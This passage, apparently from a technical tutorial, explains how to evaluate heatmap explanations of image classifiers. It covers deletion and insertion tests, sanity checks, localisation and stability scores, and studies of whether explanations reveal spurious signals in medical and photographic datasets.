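If a random order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the area is ⅓ × (0.85 + 0.65 + 0.30) = 0.60. The score of 0.37 is good only compared with 0.60. A random order might also score 0.37 for a model whose confidence drops sharply as soon as any part of the image is removed.

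An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the most important regions first, so a higher area is better. The two tests can disagree. In the earlier photograph with two identical speed-limit signs, a map that highlights only one sign does well on insertion, because the model can recognise the limit as soon as that sign is back, but badly on deletion, because the other sign stays visible. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) adds that sharp maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps score better on insertion. It argues that deletion is preferable because it at least begins with images close to the original.

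### Black patches and missing patches

A convolutional network can't process an image with a hole in it, so researchers usually paint the removed patches black or grey. The painted image is unlike the training data, and the model may respond to the paint. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, then classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. When they blacked out a random half of the patches in each of many photographs, the network's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A fall in the "flatworm" score is therefore weak evidence that the removed patches showed the worm.

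Vision transformers allow patches to be removed more cleanly, without painting over them. Jain and colleagues add the position vectors as usual and then drop the tokens of the removed patches, so the remaining tokens keep their original positions.

Attention masking has the same effect. It sets the scores of the removed tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their attention weights exactly zero. In the earlier example with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, masking the first token raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27. If the masking applies in every layer, nothing from the removed patches can reach the classifier.

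Jain and colleagues checked whether this makes the test more reliable. They made maps with LIME, a method that repeatedly hides random parts of an image and fits a linear model to the outputs. For each network, they compared four maps: its own, one from a copy trained from different starting weights, one from a network of the other type, and a random one. They then removed the patches each map ranked highest and counted how often the network's prediction changed.

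On ResNet-50 with black patches, all four maps changed the prediction at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish a real explanation from a random one. On a small vision transformer with dropped tokens, the model's own map worked best and the random map had little effect.

Another remedy is to retrain the network on images with missing patches, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar. This fixed the test for ResNet-50, but the retrained network is not the one that needed explaining. Retraining hardly changed the transformer's behaviour, which suggests that dropping tokens had not disturbed it much. Part of the advantage comes from the transformer itself, since blacking out patches also disrupted it less than it disrupted ResNet-50.

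When researchers replace pixels, their choice of replacement can decide which heatmap method ranks highest. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 methods by deletion on a ResNet-50. The ranking varied greatly between replacements such as noise, a single colour and shuffled pixels, and it was also unstable on a vision transformer.

They also prove that the best method can change with how pixels are altered, even for a model whose score is just a weighted sum of pixel values. Suppose one pixel has a value of 6 and a weight of 1, and another has a value of 1 and a weight of 3. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the score by 6, and doing the same to the second lowers it by 3. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the score by an average of 0.5 for the first pixel and 1.5 for the second, which reverses their order. Both rankings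 are correct because erasing a pixel and adding noise to it are different changes.

Insertion gave a much steadier ranking, but a map may score well on it by quickly making the image look normal. Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score builds up while the image is still very unlike a normal photograph.

Painting over the removed regions can create misleading shapes, such as an oval region on a plain background that looks like a balloon. Blurring reduces this problem, so Petsiuk and colleagues start their insertion test from a blurred image. However, blurring can leave enough detail to identify what the image shows. Picard and colleagues compared replacements and found that those that removed more information also produced stranger images. For each model, they designed a replacement image that improves this trade-off, but attention masking avoids most of the problem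 in models that allow it.

### The breast MRI study

Poolpol and colleagues compared several ways of removing patches on the same medical classifier. The classifier sorts MRI scans of single breasts into no lesion, benign and malignant. DINOv3 processes each scan slice by slice, and a second transformer combines the slices. The researchers tested seven heatmap methods on 116 scans: last-layer attention, rollout, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and three methods that combine attention with gradients (Grad-SAM, GMAR and gradient attention rollout).

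The researchers removed patches in four ways. The first two replaced each patch with "black" or "white", values ten standard deviations below or above the average and outside the range of any test scan. The third used the darkest value in the scan itself, and the fourth used attention masking. The table gives the deletion areas for four of the class-specific methods. A lower area is better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
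|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best map beat a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did worse than random. The first few black patches probably disturb the model so much that their position hardly matters. With attention masking, the best maps beat the random order by 0.176.

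Poolpol and colleagues conclude that replacing removed parts with fixed values makes all methods look similar to random removal. This is clearly true for black but not for white, where Grad-CAM beat the random order by 0.077. They also stress that the ranking depends on the replacement, yet the same two methods led in all four columns and HiResCAM always came last. The replacement changed the gaps between methods much more than their order.

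HiResCAM's poor result is surprising because it was the only method that ignored the blind region in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' convolutional network. Evidently, a method can be exact for one architecture and do badly on another.

Last-layer attention and rollout are the same for every class, which puts them at a disadvantage when the test measures confidence in one class. Poolpol and colleagues therefore made class-neutral versions of the other methods by averaging their maps over the three classes. These are the deletion areas with attention masking:

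| Method | For one class | Without class information |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | – | 0.512 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Rollout | – | 0.413 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |

(Both tables leave out GMAR, because the paper gives two different areas, 0.412 and 0.445, for the same test.)

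Last-layer attention did clearly better than a random order, so the attention map contains some information about what this model's output depends on. Grad-CAM did much better still, but it lost most of its lead over random order without class information. Its advantage over attention seems to come mainly from using information about which class to explain. Part of the decline could also be because the class-neutral versions use the absolute size of each gradient, while the originals discard negative evidence.

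Class information made almost no difference to Grad-SAM and HiResCAM, and last-layer attention performed about as well as both. So a method that starts from a class score is not necessarily more faithful than a plain attention map.

The classifier is weak, with an accuracy of 0.57, and it found 53% of the malignant cases. Poolpol and colleagues point out that an explanation should be faithful to the model whether or not the model is right. But a better classifier would probably rely on different features, and that might change the ranking of the methods.

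### Another medical comparison

Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, tested Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout on four transformers, using 520 images of blood cells and 117 breast ultrasound images. They write that Grad-CAM consistently did better, but their deletion areas are evenly split:

| Model | Blood cells, Grad-CAM | Blood cells, gradient rollout | Ultrasound, Grad-CAM | Ultrasound, gradient rollout |
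|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| DeiT | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| DINO | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Swin | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Gradient rollout did better for ViT and Swin on both sets of images. The insertion results support Grad-CAM more clearly, since it did better in six of the eight comparisons and tied in one.

Barekatain and Glocker also conclude that DINO is the easiest of the four models to explain, because Grad-CAM scored best on it. They give no scores for removing parts in a random order, so the low deletion areas could partly mean that DINO loses confidence quickly whichever parts are removed. Fragility can't be the whole explanation, because a fragile model would also recover slowly during insertion, and DINO had the highest insertion areas (0.75 and 0.72). DINO was not the most accurate model on either task, so a hospital might have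 to choose between a better classifier and better heatmaps.

### Randomising the model's weights

A heatmap can also fail in a more basic way, by not depending on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test for this that changes the model rather than the image. The test replaces the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and recomputes the heatmap after each step. If the map still looks the same once all the weights are random, it can't explain what the network learned.

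Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, the method whose "cat" and "dog" pictures were nearly identical, failed because its maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a network could only memorise which label went with which image. Guided backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the images. The researchers found such maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and has no learned weights. A map that outlines a bird may therefore show only that the bird in the photograph has clear edges.

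With two other gradient methods, the bird's shape was still visible after several layers had become random, but positive and negative values had switched so much that the rank correlation with the original map was close to zero. Someone comparing the pictures by eye would probably have missed these failures and accepted both.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes a check depends on the task and the data, so a failure doesn't always mean the method is flawed. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. If an image contains one object on an empty background, the maps for a trained and a random network may highlight the same pixels because there is nothing else to highlight.

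The first step of the check randomises only the classifier, which comes after all the attention layers. The model's answers become nonsense, but the attention map and the rollout map cannot change. They change only when the random weights reach the attention layers, so neither can reveal a fault in the classifier.

Passing the randomisation check is weak evidence of faithfulness because it shows only that the map depends on the weights. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore combine it with removal tests for their part-based bird classifier. When they randomised its learned part examples and then its later layers, the correlation between the old and new explanations fell to zero. They also removed the parts of each bird in the order of importance given by the explanation. This improved the deletion score by 15.7 percentage points over a random order, compared with at most 12.0 for the competing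 models.

### Overlap with the expected region

Localisation scores compare a heatmap with a region a person has marked. The simplest is the pointing game, which counts how often the heatmap's brightest point falls inside the marked region. Other scores measure how much the heatmap and the region overlap.

These scores measure plausibility, because the person marks what should matter, and the model may use something else. Petsiuk and colleagues imagine a model that recognises a car partly by the road underneath it. A faithful map would highlight the road and lose points for it. A map that correctly highlights the scanner's mark in the earlier breast MRI example would also lose points.

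Human expectations can still be a useful guide when the model happens to use the same evidence as people. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which studies vision-language models, needed deletion tests to show that maps of where people had looked identified important regions better than the model's raw attention did. Rollout did worst of the three.

*Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) compared last-layer attention, Grad-CAM and a 2020 method by Chefer and colleagues, using images of polyps, breast tumours, inflammation of the oesophagus and bone abnormalities. Medical experts drew boxes on 50 images from each dataset. The researchers trained four versions of the Base transformer on each task, one from scratch and three after different kinds of pretraining.

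Attention beat Grad-CAM at the pointing game in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model. Maps from Chefer and colleagues' method overlapped more with the experts' boxes than attention maps did in 13 of the 16. In Poolpol and colleagues' deletion test, Grad-CAM did better than attention. The two studies used different models and images and also measured different properties, so their results don't contradict each other.

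The pointing game can reveal little about a model. On oesophagus images, the version trained from scratch was right only 69% of the time, compared with about 85% for the other three. Yet its attention maps scored best, with the brightest point inside the box in 98% of images. The boxes in this dataset are large, so almost any central bright spot counts as a hit. On breast tumours, where the target is small, no method scored above 52%, and the average overlap with the box never exceeded 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chung and colleagues recommend exact outlines instead of boxes, but warn that spurious signals could make even those misleading.

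Nishankar and colleagues measured how much difference exact outlines make. They tested 13 heatmap methods on eight networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, leaving out unsupported combinations. The boxes around the objects covered 59% of the image on average, so a random point scored about 0.61 in the pointing game. Grad-CAM on Swin-B scored a perfect 1.00.

They then measured the share of each heatmap's total brightness that fell inside the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B dropped to 0.51, but the two scores are on different scales, since a random map would score only 0.18 on this stricter measure. Grad-CAM was still well above chance, though about half of its brightness lay outside the object. None of the gradient and Grad-CAM-type methods they scored this way exceeded 0.60 on any network.

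The ranking of the methods also changed from one network to another. When Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by the pointing game, the average correlation between the rankings for any two networks was only 0.35, where 1 means the same order. Between ResNet-50 and one version of EfficientViT, it was 0.17. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50 but 0.55, which is below chance, on that version of EfficientViT. Good results on convolutional networks are therefore a poor reason to trust a method on a newer transformer.

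The 0.35 applies only to localisation, and the benchmark provides little evidence about faithfulness. Its main faithfulness test altered 224 of an image's 50,176 pixels at a time and checked whether the output changed more when the heatmap rated those pixels as important. Every average correlation was between −0.072 and 0.085, and the differences between methods were no larger than chance would produce. Changing less than half a percent of the pixels may have too little effect on the output. Apart from using fewer repetitions, the test used the standard settings of a popular software library, so other studies that rely on those settings may have the same problem.

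### Stable maps

A heatmap that changes completely when the image changes slightly is hard to trust, so some studies also measure stability. Nishankar and colleagues recorded how much each map changed when they made small changes to the image. These are some of their results for ViT-B/16:

| Method | Change in the map (lower is more stable) | Brightest point inside the box (chance: 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
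| Rollout | 0.090 | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.186 | 0.73 |
| AttnLRP | 0.926 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 1.677 | 0.87 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.939 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 17.176 | 0.49 |

Rollout was the most stable method but located the object barely better than chance. Its maps were nearly flat, so they could not change much. A map that gave every patch the same value, whatever the image or model, would be perfectly stable without explaining anything.

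The instability scores also need careful interpretation. In a second run with 100 images, Grad-CAM++ had an average score of 18.1 but a median of only 2.0, so a few extreme images account for most of its bad average. Grad-CAM's average fell from 1.94 to 0.27 in the same run because the researchers used different software and took the features from a slightly different place in the model. Implementation can therefore affect stability more than the choice of method.

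Rollout can score better on these tests than its flat-looking maps suggest. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* found that rollout on a very small vision transformer had less than half the deletion area of the heatmaps for two families of convolutional networks. It also had the highest insertion area, so the transformer was not simply more fragile. The paper cautions that stability alone does not imply faithfulness and should be considered alongside these two scores.

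A deletion test uses only the map's ranking of the patches, so differences too small to see on the map still affect the result. In the breast MRI study, rollout's maps were spread out but clearly beat a random order. A nearly uniform map can therefore contain useful information about the model that a viewer would miss.

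## How a plausible map can hide a problem in the data

A heatmap can pass a deletion test, outline exactly what a doctor would look at and still give false reassurance, because it shows only a location in the image and the fault may be a property of what is there.

Take a classifier that calls a lesion malignant if its score is above zero, where

score = 10 × (lesion brightness − 0.6)

and the brightness is the average over the lesion's pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that benign and malignant lesions really have the same brightness, about 0.5, but all the malignant examples in the training data came from a scanner that adds 0.2. In this data, benign lesions lie near 0.5 and malignant ones near 0.7. The classifier separates them very well, and it does equally well on test images from the same hospitals.

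Both scanners image the same benign lesion. The ordinary scanner records a brightness of 0.5, which gives a score of −1 and the correct answer. The brighter scanner records 0.7, which gives +1 and a false diagnosis of cancer. If the lesion covers 100 pixels, the gradient of the score in both scans is 0.1 at each of those pixels and zero everywhere else, so the two gradient maps are identical and both outline the lesion. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's brightness gives 0.05 in one scan and 0.07 in the other, but rescaling the colours removes that difference.

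Both maps are faithful, because blacking out the lesion lowers the score to −6 and changing the rest of the image has no effect. A radiologist would also find the maps plausible. Darkening the second scan by 0.2 would change the diagnosis and could reveal the fault, but neither map gives a reason to try this.

### Six faults and what a map shows

Datasets can have many other faults, and heatmaps reveal some kinds much better than others.

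| Fault | Example | What a faithful map shows |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tag | A hospital's name in the corner of the positive scans | The tag, if the inspected image has one |
| Diffuse change | Positive images are blurrier or have a colour tint | Weak importance everywhere, often with a peak on the object |
| Signal on the object | A scanner that makes lesions brighter | The object |
| Signal absent from the inspected images | A tag that only some of the training images have | The object, or nothing unusual |
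| Wrong labels | Annotators marked one type of tumour as benign | The tumour, as evidence for "benign" |
| Near-duplicates across training and test sets | Two scans of one patient, one in each set | The lesion |

Visible tags are the easiest to find. In *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding* (2025), Kang, Anzaku and colleagues searched ImageNet for them using three vision transformers. They removed one patch token at a time and recorded how much the model's confidence in the correct class changed. One of their two scores divides the largest change outside the box around the object by the largest change inside it. For example, if the largest change outside the box is 0.30, from removing a watermark patch, and the largest change inside is 0.10, the score is 3. A score above 1 suggests a spurious signal. They found photographs in which the most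 influential patches lay on a watermark.

The brightness classifier would score zero on this test, because every influential patch lies inside the box. The test also has little to compare when the object fills the picture, so Kang and colleagues left out 11,221 of about 50,000 photographs.

A diffuse signal can have a large total effect without standing out anywhere on the map. If a colour tint adds 0.01 to the score at each of 196 patches, it adds 1.96 in all. A beak that adds 0.5 at a single patch would still dominate the map, although the tint adds almost four times as much to the score.

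*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to distinguish sheep from cows using training data that let it recognise sheep by a red patch. The network then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep but could not highlight the patch, because it wasn't in the image. The paper's own method found the training image that had most influenced the prediction and highlighted the patch in it.

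Even a visible tag is easy to miss if it is rare. If 2% of images have a tag and someone inspects the maps of 20 random images, the chance that none of them has the tag is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

When training labels are wrong, a map can accurately describe a model that has learned the wrong thing. If annotators wrongly marked one type of tumour as benign, a model trained on those labels will call it benign, and the map will highlight the tumour. A map helps more when the wrong label is in the test set, because a sensible map for a supposed error gives the reader a reason to check the label.

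Near-duplicate images across the training and test sets inflate the test score. A model that has memorised a patient's lesion from a training scan will recognise it in a test scan taken minutes later, and the map will outline the lesion in both. A map of a single image cannot show that the two sets overlap. Finding the overlap requires comparing the sets to look for nearly identical pairs of images.

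### Planting a signal on purpose

Researchers can test how often explanations reveal a fault by planting one in the training data, so that they know what the model relies on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds.

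They used three signals: a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each signal appeared with only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put a tag reading "MGH" on the images of children who had not reached puberty. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50 on the altered data.

If a network ignores a planted signal, an explanation that doesn't show the signal is correct. Adebayo and colleagues therefore first measured how much each model relied on the signal. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the target class, added the signal, and counted how many switched to that class. They called a model spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and all three signals.

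They then tested four heatmap methods based on gradients: plain gradients, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. To compare two maps, they used a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high.

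The three main measures cover different situations:

- The known-signal measure compares the spurious model's map of an image that contains the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps of the spurious and the normal model for images without the signal. A high value is bad, because someone who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
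- The false-alarm measure compares the maps of the two models for images with the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal model then appears to rely on the signal too.

These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Signal and measure | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
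| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods marked the tag fairly well when the image contained it, and results for the stripes were similar. None of them marked the blurred background, even though the researchers knew exactly where it was. The result for the blur is less certain, because another table in the paper's appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

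Because of the false alarms, a tag highlighted on a map is weak evidence that the model uses it. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal model's maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.46 to 0.61, not far below the values for the spurious model. On the dog photographs, plain gradients gave 0.76 for the normal model and 0.71 for the spurious one, so the maps were slightly closer to this ideal for the model that ignored the tag than for the model that relied on it.

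The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. The paper concludes from them that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. But for three of the four methods the values are below 0.4, which is only weak similarity by the paper's own rule, so the two models' maps of ordinary images did differ. That difference might not help anyone, because a person checking a single model has no normal version to compare it with, and two normal models trained from different starting weights could also have different maps. The maps were much more alike (0.75) for the fourth method, guided backpropagation, which often traces outlines whatever the model has learned.

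### Concepts and training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that are not heatmaps. The first, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user chooses, such as a hospital tag. The user collects images that contain the concept and trains a linear classifier to separate their internal vectors from those of other images. The classifier's weights give a direction in the latent space, and TCAV checks whether moving an image's vector in that direction raises the class score.

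TCAV detected the models' reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but it had trouble with the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and particular finger joints, the scores of the spurious and normal models did not differ significantly. So TCAV can confirm that a model relies on a visible signal, but only if someone already suspects that signal. It did give fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

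The second method, influence functions, estimates which training images had the largest effect on a prediction. When the inspected image had the planted signal, more of the top-ranked training images also had it if the model relied on the signal than if it did not. Someone looking at those images could notice that they all carry a tag.

However, a common way to score this method would hide the fault. It measures the share of the most influential training images that belong to the same class as the inspected image, on the assumption that a sound model learns about a class from its members. This share rose for the spurious models, as expected given that all the images with the tag belonged to one class, so the score makes a faulty model look better.

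### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, because similarity scores don't show what a person would conclude from an explanation. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. They all looked at a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals.

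The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the methods led people who had not been told about the signals to reject the spurious model. Even among those who had been told, only the TCAV group gave it a median rating below the middle of the scale. TCAV tests a named concept, which probably makes a fault easier to recognise than a bright spot on a picture does.

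The explanations may still have had some effect on the uninformed group. Their median rating for the spurious model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three explanations. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the spurious model's median rating was also lower than the normal model's. People who saw influential training images gave both models a 3, so those images may only have made them more cautious about any model. A rating of 3 means that people are undecided, which would do little to stop a hospital from using the spurious model.

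### Evidence from vision transformers

Adebayo and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and gradient-based heatmaps, so their results don't directly apply to attention maps or vision transformers. Kang and colleagues used transformers, but they looked for signals already in the data, and such a search can't show how many faults it missed.

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied attention to text on chest X-rays. They started with a Base vision transformer trained on everyday photographs and found one head, in layer 8, that often attends to the top left corner, where many scans have writing. In 123 of 200 X-rays, the head gave corner patches more than twice as much attention on average as patches in the centre. When the researchers replaced the corner with texture from the surrounding area, the head's attention to it fell in 158 of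 the 200 images. This is good evidence that the writing attracts the head's attention.

They then switched the head off in a transformer trained to recognise chest diseases. The predicted disease changed in 4.9% of the images where the head attends to the corner and 5.2% of the other images. Switching off two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. If the model used the writing through these heads, its predictions should have changed more often in the first group, but neither difference was significant.

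Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the model also stores the information about the writing elsewhere, so testing its outputs cannot reveal the fault. Redundancy can hide an effect, as with the two speed-limit signs. But the results fit equally well with a model that attends to the writing and doesn't use it for the diagnosis. The head attended to the corner before the model had seen any diagnostic labels, so this attention alone is not evidence of a learned shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues' reliance test could help settle the question because it changes the signal in the image and counts how many predictions change.

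Muhumuza and Kalenzi also suggest that training on X-rays may entrench the behaviour, because the share of affected images rose from 61.5% to 62.5%. That is a difference of two images out of 200, far too small to support the claim, and the average ratio of corner to centre attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2. The results better support the finding that training did not remove the behaviour, since 121 of the 123 affected images stayed affected.

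### Information that people cannot see

People may fail to find a fault even when the explanation contains enough information to reveal it. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations contain that information by replacing the human viewer with a classifier. For each type of planted signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means it found no useful information.

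The models had to recognise shapes in two sets of simple computer-generated images, dSprites and 3dshapes. The signals were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The table gives the scores for heatmaps made with integrated gradients. "Unaffected images" don't contain the signal and belong to classes that never had it in training.

| Signal | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unaffected images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unaffected images |
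|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier could nearly always identify a spurious model from a heatmap of an image unrelated to the signal. Cardozo and colleagues found nothing in these maps that a person could have used to detect the fault. Learning the shortcut had evidently changed how the models processed all the images. This fits the low cause-for-concern values in the earlier experiments, where the maps of spurious and normal models also differed on ordinary images.

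On dSprites, the most influential training images gave the classifier more information than heatmaps did, with scores of 0.80 to 0.89 over all images, but on 3dshapes they gave much less.

Cardozo and colleagues present the test as a way to detect unknown signals, but the classifier has already learned from 70 models with the same fault, so the signal is unknown only to someone who looks at a single map. An auditor usually has just one model, without a collection like this to learn from, and a classifier trained on models that rely on a stripe may not recognise a model with another fault. The experiment is good evidence that heatmaps can contain information about a fault, but it doesn't provide a way to extract that information when nobody knows what to look for.

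They also criticise the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In an artificial test, an ideal heatmap scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure, but a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues report that two unrelated natural images usually score below 0.005, so the meaning of a score evidently depends on the kind of picture. A score of 0.65 is therefore most useful when compared with the scores of other maps from the same dataset, such as those of the normal model.

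### Planted signals on chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained models to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and added a signal to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. The signal was a hospital tag, a set of bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction at the bottom of the image. The test images had the signal in the same proportions, so the models' scores rose as more positive images carried it, and were almost perfect when all of them did.

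Sun and colleagues tested five explanation methods on a ResNet-50: guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP, and Gifsplanation, which generates altered versions of the image. LIME and SHAP both hide parts of the image in many combinations to estimate how much each part contributes. The researchers also tested Attri-Net, a classifier that first produces a map for each disease and then bases its prediction on these maps.

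The main measure is the share of the planted signal that falls within the 10% of pixels an explanation ranks highest. A random map would score about 0.1. The test includes only images where adding the signal changes the prediction, so the model certainly relies on the signal in those cases.

SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP was extremely good at finding the tag but had trouble with the bright lines. This is probably because it scores whole blocks of pixels, and a small tag fits into a block more easily than a long thin line. In the examples with bright lines, only Attri-Net highlighted them in a way a person could understand. Guided backpropagation did poorly because it scored about the same whether or not the model relied on the signal.

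Guided backpropagation had the best known-signal scores in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, but a method that traces every outline will mark a tag in the image for both spurious and normal models. Such a method looks good when tested only on spurious models, so testing it on normal models as well is needed to reveal the problem.

Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty behaviour, which goes further than their evidence. All three signals were visible, every scored image contained one, and the measure used its exact location. No people took part, so the study doesn't show whether a doctor who knew nothing about the tag would notice it on the map and understand what it meant.

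### Faults in models trained without labels

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from faults that nobody planted. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looked for such faults in models that learn without labels for a particular task. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of the people around him.) Developers build many other systems on these models, so one fault can spread to all of them.

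They first studied PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. A simple classifier that used its image vectors separated COVID-19 scans from others with 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. The scans came from two collections, one with both positive and negative scans and one with only negative scans. The classifier was right about every scan in the all-negative collection, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative scans in the mixed collection as positive.

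An ordinary heatmap explains one score for one image. Kauffmann and colleagues wanted to know why the model treated two scans as similar, so they used BiLRP, an extension of relevance propagation to pairs of images. If the similarity of images x and x′ is the dot product of their vectors, the contribution of patch i in the first image together with patch j in the second is

B_ij = Σ_k R_ik R′_jk

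where R_ik is the relevance of patch i for entry k of the first vector, and R′_jk is the same for patch j and the second vector. A pair of patches gets a high value if both support the same entries. For pairs of COVID-19 scans, the highest values connected the written annotations in one image with those in the other. The model was right that the scans belonged together, but mainly because both had writing on them.

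The same method suggested that the original CLIP model used logos to match photographs of garbage trucks. Kauffmann and colleagues checked this by adding a logo to every image in a test with eight types of vehicle. The accuracy of a classifier based on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, but an ordinary network trained with labels hardly changed (83.8% to 83.2%). After they removed the features in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, the classifier's accuracy was 85.2% without the logos and 85.0% with them. Changing the images and the model in this way confirms the explanation much more convincingly than the maps alone could.

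Their second case is a real counterpart to the brightness example. D2Neighbors detects manufacturing defects by measuring how far a new image is from its nearest neighbours among images of intact products, using the sum of squared pixel differences as the distance. In the pixel heatmaps, most of the importance was on the defect and a smaller share was on the background. Someone who saw only these maps could easily have approved the model.

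Kauffmann and colleagues then explained the same score by frequency instead of location. High frequencies are fine changes from one pixel to the next, and low frequencies are gradual changes across the image. Their method converts the image to frequencies and back before the model processes it. This leaves the model's output unchanged but lets them assign relevance to each frequency.

Suppose images have only two pixels, and a new image differs from a normal one by 3 at the first pixel and by 1 at the second. The squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10, so a heatmap gives 90% of the importance to the first pixel. The same differences can also be split into a shared part, (3 + 1)/√2, and a contrast between neighbours, (3 − 1)/√2. Their squares are 8 and 2, which also add up to 10. The contrast, which captures fine detail, therefore accounts for 20% of the distance, but the heatmap doesn't reveal this.

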